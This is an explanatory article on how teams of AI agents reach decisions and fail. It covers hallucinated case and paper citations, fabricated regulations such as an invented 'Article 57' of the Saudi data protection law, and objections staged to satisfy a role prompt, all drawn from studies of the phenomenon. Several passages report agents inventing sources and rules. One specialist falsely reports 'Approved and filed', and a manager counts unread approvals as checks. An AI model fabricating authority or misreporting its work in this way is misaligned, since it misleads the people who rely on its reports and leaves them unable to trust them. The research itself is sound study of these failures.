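# Hallucinated citations, fabricated regulations and performative disagreement in teams of AI agents

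## How a team of AI agents reaches a decision, and where false authority enters

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that divide a task and write to one another until one of them files a result. Developers use or propose such teams for writing software, finding security holes in code, handling customer records and drafting legal documents. The agents usually have job titles such as researcher, compliance officer, critic or manager, and they settle questions in prose. Their exchange can go wrong even when the final document looks sound. An agent may cite a source that does not exist or invoke a rule that no authority made. An agent assigned to object may raise objections that carry no information about the plan.

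### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it keeps nothing between requests and cannot look anything up. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the bare model a stateless response generator, limited to what it learned in training. Unless someone gives the model the text of a law, whatever it writes about that law comes from its training.

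An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, can call tools, and acts on what they return. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search a database for a phrase. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In most set-ups the model can also answer without making a request, and that answer has the same form as one written after a lookup.

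Qi and colleagues describe the loop formally. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ and retrieves relevant information from its memory *m*ₜ. It reasons over both, makes a plan, picks an action *u*ₜ and carries it out through a tool, which returns *o*ₜ. The memory then becomes *m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ) is the record of the step and ψ is the rule for storing it. In a team, the observation is often a message from another agent. That message enters the same memory as a passage fetched from a statute. The formula has no term for whether anyone has checked either, though a designer can add one.

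An agent becomes a compliance officer or a critic mostly through a role prompt, a few lines of instruction that come before the task. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran debates in which they prompted a "skeptic" to challenge weak reasoning and search for inconsistencies, and a "verifier" to check whether proposed answers fitted the question and the debate so far. Such a prompt doesn't give an agent legal knowledge or access to statutes. Two agents with different titles may be the same model given different instructions.

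Job titles may also affect a team of agents less than they seem to. Pitre and colleagues compared teams that differed in only one factor and found that explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar result. Groups of agents had twelve hours to build a computer game. Some groups had prescribed roles, some had a "CEO" agent whose assignments the rest had to take, and some had neither. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions.

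### How text passes from one agent to the next

Each agent has its own context, meaning the text its model can currently read. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a network of computers in which each machine has only local memory and receives information about the others through messages. An agent that receives another agent's conclusion therefore gets the work behind it only if the other agent sends that too.

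Agents can pass text to one another in several ways. According to Anthropic, agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a prompt and getting back a response. An agent then receives a colleague's opinion in the same place it would receive a search result. Agents may also have a shared workspace that all of them can read and write to; in Anthropic's game experiment, this was a forum and a common store of code. The agents in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) had no shared files. They worked in sealed containers with tools for listing the other agents, sending a message and waiting for replies, and only the lead agent could file the finished result.

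That lead is often a manager agent, which hands out parts of the task and combines the results. Its only information about the matter may be what other agents have written. In most of the debates Pitre and colleagues ran, if the agents had not agreed after five rounds, a moderator picked the final answer based only on their answers and explanations. In their hierarchical runs, a supervisor could at least ask follow-up questions.

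False authority enters at these handovers. Across more than 2,500 recorded runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent fetching or querying a source again to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. In one run, on a zoning compliance report, the lead agent stated that nobody had provided the text of the local ordinance, and it took every standard it cited from the report's own summary of the rules. The only other agent in the team had excerpts from the ordinance, but the lead never contacted it. The memorandum disclosed that the text was missing, and the standards may well have been right. It still relied on a second-hand account of the law, and it scored 0.91 out of 1.

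Anthropic tested how well models chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. But the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one, whereas a team with a single compliance agent has no second report on the law to compare with the first.

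### An invented example: "Article 57"

In this invented example, a company wants to launch a fitness app in Saudi Arabia and keep its users' data on servers abroad. It consults a team of four agents: a manager, a researcher, a compliance agent and a critic.

The manager divides the work, and the researcher reports on the market. The compliance agent, without having made any tool calls, writes that Article 57 of the Personal Data Protection Law allows a foreign operator to store health data abroad if it files a notice thirty days before launch. The critic, whose role prompt requires at least one concern about every plan, objects that the sign-up screens are too long. The researcher shortens them, and the critic approves. The manager records that the legal basis is confirmed and the critic's concern is resolved, and signs off on the launch.

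The law is real, and it would almost certainly apply to an app of this kind. MISA's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2025), the English text on the Saudi Ministry of Investment's site, defines personal data to include names, contact numbers, bank details and photographs. According to the National Society for Human Rights' *نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2025), an Arabic booklet of the statute, the law was issued by Royal Decree M/19 and has forty-three articles. Article 43 brought the law into force 720 days after its publication in the official gazette, on 14 September 2023, as DataGuidance's *PDPL amendments published, PDPL to enter into force in September 2023* explains. The compliance agent cited Article 57, which does not exist.

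The reference to Article 57 is a hallucinated citation, a reference produced by a model that matches no real source or joins parts of different real sources. The statute exists but has no Article 57. A model that continues text plausibly can write a false article number as easily as a true one. The thirty-day notice is a fabricated regulation, a law, article, standard or internal policy that an agent states as binding although no authority made it in that form. The two failures often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the agent had cited Article 20 for its notice rule, the article would have been real but the rule would still have been fabricated. If it had cited a real duty under the wrong article number, only the citation would have been wrong.

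The critic's complaint is performative disagreement, an objection that an agent would raise whether or not the proposal is flawed, or that cannot affect the decision. We can tell from the critic's role prompt, which would have led it to complain about a perfectly lawful plan too. This would be harder to see in a real transcript, because the screens may really have been too long, and the log would show a critic that objected, got a change and was satisfied.

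The manager counts two approvals as two checks, although neither agent has read the law, and so bases its decision on a permission that another agent made up.

### What the existing taxonomies cover

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which later work often refers to. Cemri and colleagues closely read 150 traces, the full records of runs, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and deficient verification of the task. Their dataset holds over 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks, the software kits developers use to build such teams. Annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This high score indicates that people applied the labels consistently, but it doesn't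 measure whether the list is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it is.

Two taxonomies from October 2026 cover failures that MAST treats only briefly. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied agents that hold private information and act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They identified 20 failure modes from 488 scenarios and put them in four groups: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, and conduct. Pitre and colleagues studied communication in 3,211 multi-round debates that ended in a wrong answer. They sorted the failures into six parent categories, including failures to reach consensus properly, recover from an error, and use evidence well.

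The manager's sign-off fits easily into all three. In MAST, it belongs in the verification group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses that group for a very similar case, in which the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without verifying that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. Shekkizhar and colleagues have two modes that fit, "no re-check" and treating a colleague's report of evidence as the evidence. Pitre and colleagues describe "premature consensus", in which agents go along with an agreement without independently verifying the answer.

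The invented article fits much less well, because none of the 14 modes in MAST is about making up a source or a rule. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agent teams, maps hallucination onto the MAST modes of conversation reset, task derailment, and a mismatch between reasoning and action. But the compliance agent kept to its task, lost no context and acted in line with what it had written.

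Shekkizhar and colleagues come closer with "asserted capability", their mode for agents that claim an action or approval that never took place. In one contract negotiation, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where there should have been one. This false authority concerns an act within the run. The researchers detect such claims by comparing what an agent tells its counterpart with the log of what it did. The log could show that the compliance agent never opened the law, but not whether Article 57 exists. Another of their modes covers approvals and policies applied outside their period of validity, which assumes that the authority was once real. The gap is partly deliberate, since they set out to classify failures that arise from the separation between agents, not general flaws of the models.

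Only Pitre and colleagues explicitly name fabrication. Their label "weak, fabricated, or unsupported evidence grounding" would cover a hallucinated citation, though it does not distinguish an invented source from a real one that proves too little. The label does not mention rules. Their debates were about benchmark questions in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and general knowledge, and none of the eight datasets consists of compliance work, so they had little reason to make binding rules a separate category.

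The categories closest to staged objections describe something else. One, from Shekkizhar and colleagues, is "detection without consequence". In one of their security incidents, an analyst agent identified the compromised machine and told the lead that it had contained the wrong one, but still entered the wrong machine in its own final record. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked and the release engineer shipped it anyway. They classify this case under private instructions that override evidence. The block could not stop the release, so it meets half of the definition of performative disagreement. But both objectors had found a real flaw, while the critic in the invented case had found nothing.

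Pitre and colleagues have a label for unresolved conflict masked by agreement, with 153 traces, but it requires a real conflict. Their "dogmatic disagreement" label, with five traces, is for agents that refuse to revise, whereas the critic gave way at once. "Sycophancy" has only one trace. This probably reflects the labelling more than the agents' behaviour, because each observation received one primary label, and "premature consensus", with 1,913 traces, already includes agents that agree because others do.

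None of the three taxonomies has a category for objections without content, and it is not obvious how their method could have produced one. All three are based on records of what agents wrote. To tell that the complaint about the sign-up screens was empty, an annotator would need to know what the critic would have written about a plan without flaws, but the record contains only the plan the team had.

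## Citations to sources that do not exist

An invented source is easier to recognise than an empty objection, because people can look it up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) recounts the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York attorney whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. People had occasionally cited invented precedents before that, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University give an example from 2009 in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). By combining their own research with public datasets, they have found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing from year to year.

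### Five kinds of citation error

An American case citation names the parties and then gives the case's location in a series of printed volumes. "15 F.3d 1338" means page 1338 of volume 15 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A careful lawyer adds the exact page that supports the point, and often a quotation. Any of these parts can be wrong, and Liu and colleagues sort the errors into five types. They constructed the wrong-page example below for a test, and the other examples come from real filings.

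| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent source | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. |
| Name and reference that do not match | An attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. |
| Wrong page | The citation gives page 511 of a decision, but the passage is on page 514. |
| Altered quotation | A plaintiff suing a video game publisher quoted words from *Chambers v. NASCO* that do not appear in that decision. |
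| Real source that does not support the claim | An attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on identifying defamatory words. The decision contains nothing on this. |

Liu and colleagues call all five errors hallucinations. This section counts only non-existent cases and mismatched names as hallucinated citations. A wrong page, an altered quotation or an unsupported claim involves a real source, and someone has to read that source to find the error. The distinction matters for every rate below because most studies count only errors that can be found by looking up the citation.

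A false scientific reference can cite a paper that does not exist or give the wrong details for a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2027), a computing education conference paper by Denny, Barbre and colleagues, reproduces two false references found in one published article. The first is to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", supposedly on pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference volume. Denny, Barbre and colleagues could find no work with that title, and no article in the volume starts on page 36. The second gives the title of a real 2023 paper but has the wrong year and lists as authors three people who did not write it.

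### Why a model writes a false reference

A model writes a reference as it writes everything else, by continuing the text plausibly. References follow a strict form, and a model sees so many in training that it rarely gets the form wrong. It is more likely to get the details wrong, because many of them can't be inferred from the rest of the reference. For example, the names of the parties to a lawsuit don't determine the volume or page where the case was published. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the main theoretical work on the subject, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Without searching the web, each model gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but incorrect.

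Kalai and colleagues prove that training leads to such errors even if every document in the training data is true. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. Half of the statements in the judging task come from the training distribution and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can serve as the judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and reject it otherwise. If *err* is the probability that the model writes something false, and *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements it misjudges, then

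*err* ≥ 2 · *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it. When the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives too little probability to something it should have learned. The missing probability must go elsewhere, and most of it goes to false statements if they far outnumber true ones. The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training data. Standard training on text keeps this gap small.

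For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is simpler. The error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, ignoring correction terms that are small when there is a lot of data and many possible wrong answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many the data missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

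Volume and page numbers are much like birthdays in this respect. A landmark judgment appears with the same numbers in thousands of documents, while an obscure one may appear in only one. Studies of references fit the theory fairly well. According to the literature reviewed in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), when models cite real works, the title is the part they most often get right and the DOI, an arbitrary identifying string, is the part they most often get wrong. Models can partly guess a title from the subject, but not a DOI. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models across 40 fields of computer science and found that hallucination rates rose with the publication year the model gave, reaching 98.75% for 2025, probably because models have had little chance to read about papers that recent.

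Copying from bad training data seems to play a smaller part in fabricated citations. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that fabricated references generally made up new ones and rarely repeated fabrications already in the literature.

A model that lacks the details of a reference could still answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30% sure of a citation can expect 0.3 points if it gives the citation and zero if it abstains, so a model trained to do well on such tests should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model how confident it must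 be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the same 30% guess has an expected score of −6.

Training on human preferences may also encourage fabrication. Raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models trained on these ratings receive more reward for a plausible fabrication than for admitting ignorance.

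The argument about grading shows that guessing is the best strategy under these tests, but not how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from them. Kalai repeated the argument in an MIT lecture in March 2026, which Horokh and Rizzo wrote up as *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), and again recommended correcting the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* replies to such claims that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This seems the better argument for citations, since a researcher agent doesn't have to produce a reference for everything it is asked, though whether current models do abstain is an empirical question.

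### How often models invent sources

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They modelled the prompts on real filings that courts had flagged, and each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT in its time. The models produced over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial database, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not belong to the reference. One draft cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

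The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Progress was uneven, but GPT-5.1 still invented cases only about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5. These rates cover a single developer's models and don't count real cases cited for claims they don't support.

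The experiment's results are hard to explain by thin training data alone. GPT-3.5 had the highest error rate even though it mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 citations by other documents. For GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105. Rarity may well explain which references a given model gets wrong, but something else must have improved between the two generations.

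More citations, and more obscure ones, also take more work to check. Newer models put more citations into each document. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a brief with twenty has about a 74% chance. A lawyer will recognise a landmark case at once but has to look up an obscure one, possibly in a database that costs money. Searching for a case that doesn't exist can take especially long, because not finding it in one place is weak evidence that it was made up. When the person filing the document skips this work, it falls to judges, law clerks and the other side's lawyers. People representing themselves are in the worst position, since they usually have no access to commercial databases and often don't know that a model can make up a case.

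The best figures for models released in 2026 come from the biomedical study, published in September. Fabrication rates across its 26 models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, and 31.8% were correct in every detail the researchers checked. These rates are far higher than those for legal drafts, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Among each developer's models, the smallest did worst.

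Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, partly because it answered only about half of the prompts. If about 10% of all its responses were fabricated, then roughly one in five of the references it did provide was false. Abstaining reduces fabrication, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, but only one other model declined a substantial share of the prompts. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that extra computation can also help.

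Supplying the sources makes a much larger difference. In the experiments in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose about ten references from a supplied list of papers. In the first round, no model cited anything outside the list more than 1.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 0.09% of the time. The compliance agent that cited Article 57 had no such list. If it had searched for the statute, the same model might well have cited it correctly.

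### False references in published papers

Authors can remove a false reference before they publish, so rates in the literature are much lower than rates in experiments. They are also harder to measure, because a reference may be missing from a database because a model invented it, someone misspelled the title, or the database is incomplete. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) used another model to search the web for 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that had not matched a large database. Of these, 21 were real works that the matching had missed, 51 were real works under an inaccurate title, and 28 were fabricated. Of 100 unmatched titles from the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were fabricated.

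Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

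Topaz and colleagues checked the 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, using a method that Badalova and Mayr describe in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). A program looked up each identifier and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model helped to screen out false alarms, and people validated results by hand. If the publication existed but the identifier was wrong, the reference counted as an error, not as a fabrication. *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (Practical Neurology, 2026) notes that the audit tested how many of its hits were right but not how many fabrications it had missed.

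The largest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. After a language model had removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and the researchers searched for these in Google Scholar. Some references failed such searches even before ChatGPT, so they took the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository for social science and law. Assuming that the trend held to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations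 for 2025.

Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central is a statistical estimate, and nobody has confirmed the references behind it one by one. It is about twenty times the rate in the *Lancet* audit of similar papers. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in that audit, or around 0.013% of references, given some 39 checked references per paper. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team could count. Topaz and colleagues had to skip any invented reference without an identifier, while the excess of unmatched titles that Zhao and colleagues measured may include real papers whose titles a model garbled, the largest group in the GPT-5.1 sample. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, which is plausible for false titles but less so for entirely invented works.

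In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe extracted over 740,000 citations from 17,842 papers at three leading language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program flagged citations that appeared to come from this field but had no close title match in several databases, and the researchers checked the flagged citations by hand in 2,950 papers. They counted a reference as hallucinated if a search found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Nine out of ten flagged papers had none, so a failed title match is weak evidence on its own. Among papers with four or more flagged references, however, about three-quarters contained a hallucinated one.

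Denny and colleagues were even stricter, counting a reference as hallucinated only if a search failed to find it and it contained provably false details. They confirmed three hallucinated references at their field's main conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL in 2026 found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

The studies found a steep rise since 2024, despite using different definitions and databases. None proves that a model wrote any particular reference. The *Lancet* team also mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. Sakai and colleagues note that authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Still, Zhao and colleagues found more false references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models, and it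 is hard to think of another cause that would affect so many fields at once.

Reviewers do not catch most of these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. An agent searching the literature can then find an invented work cited in a real paper.

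### Research agents that search the web

A research agent searches the web, reads pages and writes a report with links. It does not have to cite sources from memory, and most of the sources it cites exist. Rao and colleagues tested links from ten models and agents released in 2024 and 2025, and found that between 5% and 18% were dead. They classed a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved the page. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links were hallucinated, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive missed.

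In that study, the two "deep research" agents invented 10.7% of their links on average, against 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. The average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the links and invented 13.3% of its own, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to addresses it has visited, but they could not see inside either system.

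Newer models rarely give a dead link. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support, with 76.8%.

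When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their cited sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the grading, and the researchers calibrated it on only 50 to 100 judgments. Their software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without one, so some links may have been marked as failing to support claims they were never meant to support. But neither problem would obviously cause such a steep fall as searching increased.

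Many research agents are teams. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors to individual members of three open-source systems, in which searchers summarise pages, researchers write notes and an orchestrator assembles the report. They checked whether each agent's inputs supported the sentences sampled from its output, and whether those sentences carried over the right citations. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher made a mistake in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated with the orchestrator, because much of what the other agents write never reaches the report. Around 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

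AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it took from single documents, but in 62% of the sentences it wrote when summarising all the results of a search. The sample was small, with 20 questions and up to 200 sentences per agent, and the automatic labels agreed with human annotators in 76% of cases, but the difference is too large for these limitations to matter much.

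## Rules and regulations that do not exist

An invented rule can do more damage than an invented citation, because a citation supports only one claim, while a rule determines what a team may do next. In the fitness app example, an invented notice rule was enough for the manager to approve the launch.

Most fabricated regulations contain something real, such as an existing statute or a duty that applies in another country, but no authority issued the rule as the agent states it.

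### Forms of fabricated regulation

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested models on several forms of this error in citations of two laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law from the fitness app example. The crudest form is citing an article number beyond the end of the law. Anyone who knows that the Saudi law has 43 articles can reject "Article 57" without reading the law.

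An agent can also cite an article that exists but covers another subject. Article 20 of the GDPR, for example, lets people take their data to another service. If an agent cites it for the duty to report a data breach, the duty is real and only the citation is wrong, so a company that follows the advice will still report its breaches. If the agent cites it for a fixed compensation of 500 euros, the rule itself is fabricated, because the GDPR provides for no such compensation. To tell these cases apart, someone has to search the rest of the law for the claimed rule.

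Some of the rules that agents wrongly apply were once in force. For example, an agent that applies Article 32 of the Saudi law today is using a rule that a royal decree has repealed.

Other rules exist, but at a different legal level from the one the agent cites. The Saudi law leaves the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach to its implementing regulations, the more detailed rules issued under a law. An agent that attributes the deadline to the law itself still gets the company to report on time, but a colleague who looks for the deadline in the law won't find it and may conclude that there is none. Someone who checks only the law for amendments could also miss a change to the deadline.

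An agent may carry a rule over from another jurisdiction. The GDPR gives people rights to object to the use of their data and to avoid purely automated decisions. According to Alrajeh, Saudi Arabia's data protection law contains neither right. A model trained on far more text about the GDPR might still attribute them to the Saudi law.

Finally, the rule may be an organisation's own, such as a refund policy or a security standard. These rules are often harder to check than statutes because many organisations don't publish them. An agent can also invent an approval, which is permission for a single case, as the contract specialist did when it reported "Approved and filed" in one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs.

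### The GDPR and the Saudi data protection law

Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law and asked every question in both Arabic and English. For each law, 24 direct questions asked which article governs a matter such as sending data abroad. Another 18 asked the model to confirm that an article covers a particular subject, and half of these named the wrong subject. The remaining 18 were trap questions about rules that the law does not contain. One asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline.

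The models had to answer from memory, without the text of either law. They were told to rely only on the law's actual articles, and they could answer that there was no such article or that they were unsure. These options meant that the models never had to invent an answer, whereas a model that must name an article will name a wrong one whenever it doesn't know the right one.

Alrajeh used three models that anyone could access for free in July 2026. Daily limits on free use stopped the experiment at 372 of the planned 720 answers.

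| Model | Answers (of 240) | Direct questions correct, GDPR | Direct questions correct, Saudi law | Fabrications in all answers, GDPR | Fabrications in all answers, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

When asked directly about the Saudi law, the models gave a false article 60% to 77% of the time. Asking in English instead of Arabic made no consistent difference. Alrajeh concludes that the models have trouble with the law itself rather than with Arabic, and attributes this to how rarely the law appears in training data. This fits Kalai and colleagues' prediction about facts a model has seldom seen.

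The traps test what models do when the right answer is that no rule exists. The models recognised this in 89% of their answers on the GDPR but only 50% on the Saudi law, where they supplied an article in nearly all other cases. The traps about deadlines at the wrong legal level had the highest fabrication rate, six of nine answers. Two of the four answers about the repealed Article 32 gave it some content. The scoring counts any such content as fabrication, so it does not distinguish a model that remembers the old text from one that makes something up. These two results show that the errors occur, but there are too few answers to estimate reliably how often.

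The confirmation questions are much like a manager agent asking a colleague to confirm an article number. The models accepted a wrong pairing in 19% of 52 answers and confirmed a correct one in 58%. They had some knowledge, then, but these figures combine both laws, and much of that knowledge may concern the GDPR.

The models also stated their confidence, which was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 91% of fabrications. It averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so a manager that accepted only confident answers would let most of the false ones through.

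The wrong article numbers followed patterns. When a question about the Saudi law had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one. Picking at random among the other articles would do this at most about 14% of the time, so the models seem to have a rough idea of where a subject comes in the law. They also repeated a few wrong articles, citing Article 13, on what a company must tell people about their data, twelve times. But when they invented a Saudi version of a well-known GDPR right, they had 15 opportunities to reuse the GDPR's article number and never did.

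"Article 57" is therefore unusually easy to catch. The typical fabrication in this experiment cited a real article from roughly the right part of the law, so a reader would have to open the law to notice the mistake.

The gap between the two laws is too large to be due to the small samples, but the figures for individual models are less certain. Gemini's 40% is probably based on about ten answers. The questions were in random order, so the missing answers should not favour either law. One person checked all the reference answers against the official texts. The choice of models is a more important limit. Alrajeh chose free ones because many people and small organisations in the region depend on them, but a company that can pay can use much stronger ones.

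### Invented sections of Thai law

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models, including small ones and the strongest current ones, on 500 cases from the decisions of three Thai courts. Each model was asked for a verdict, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. In one setting, the model had only the question and the date of the case. In another, it could also search the laws in force on that date. The study separately measured how much worse answers get when a model reads the current text of a law that has changed since the court's decision.

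A program looked up the cited sections in a database of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the law did not exist or had no such section. From memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of theirs. Small open-weight models invented a far larger share.

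| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Invented sections, with search tool | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |

A search tool eliminated most invented sections when the model used it. OpenThaiGPT never used it, and its rate of invented sections stayed the same. OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model trained specifically for Thai law, never searched either, and 19.4% of the sections it cited with the tool available did not exist. The compliance agent in the fitness app example made the same mistake when it wrote about Article 57 without calling any tools. Specialized training helped only modestly in GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which invented 11.1%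 of the sections it cited from memory, compared with 14.9% for the model it was based on.

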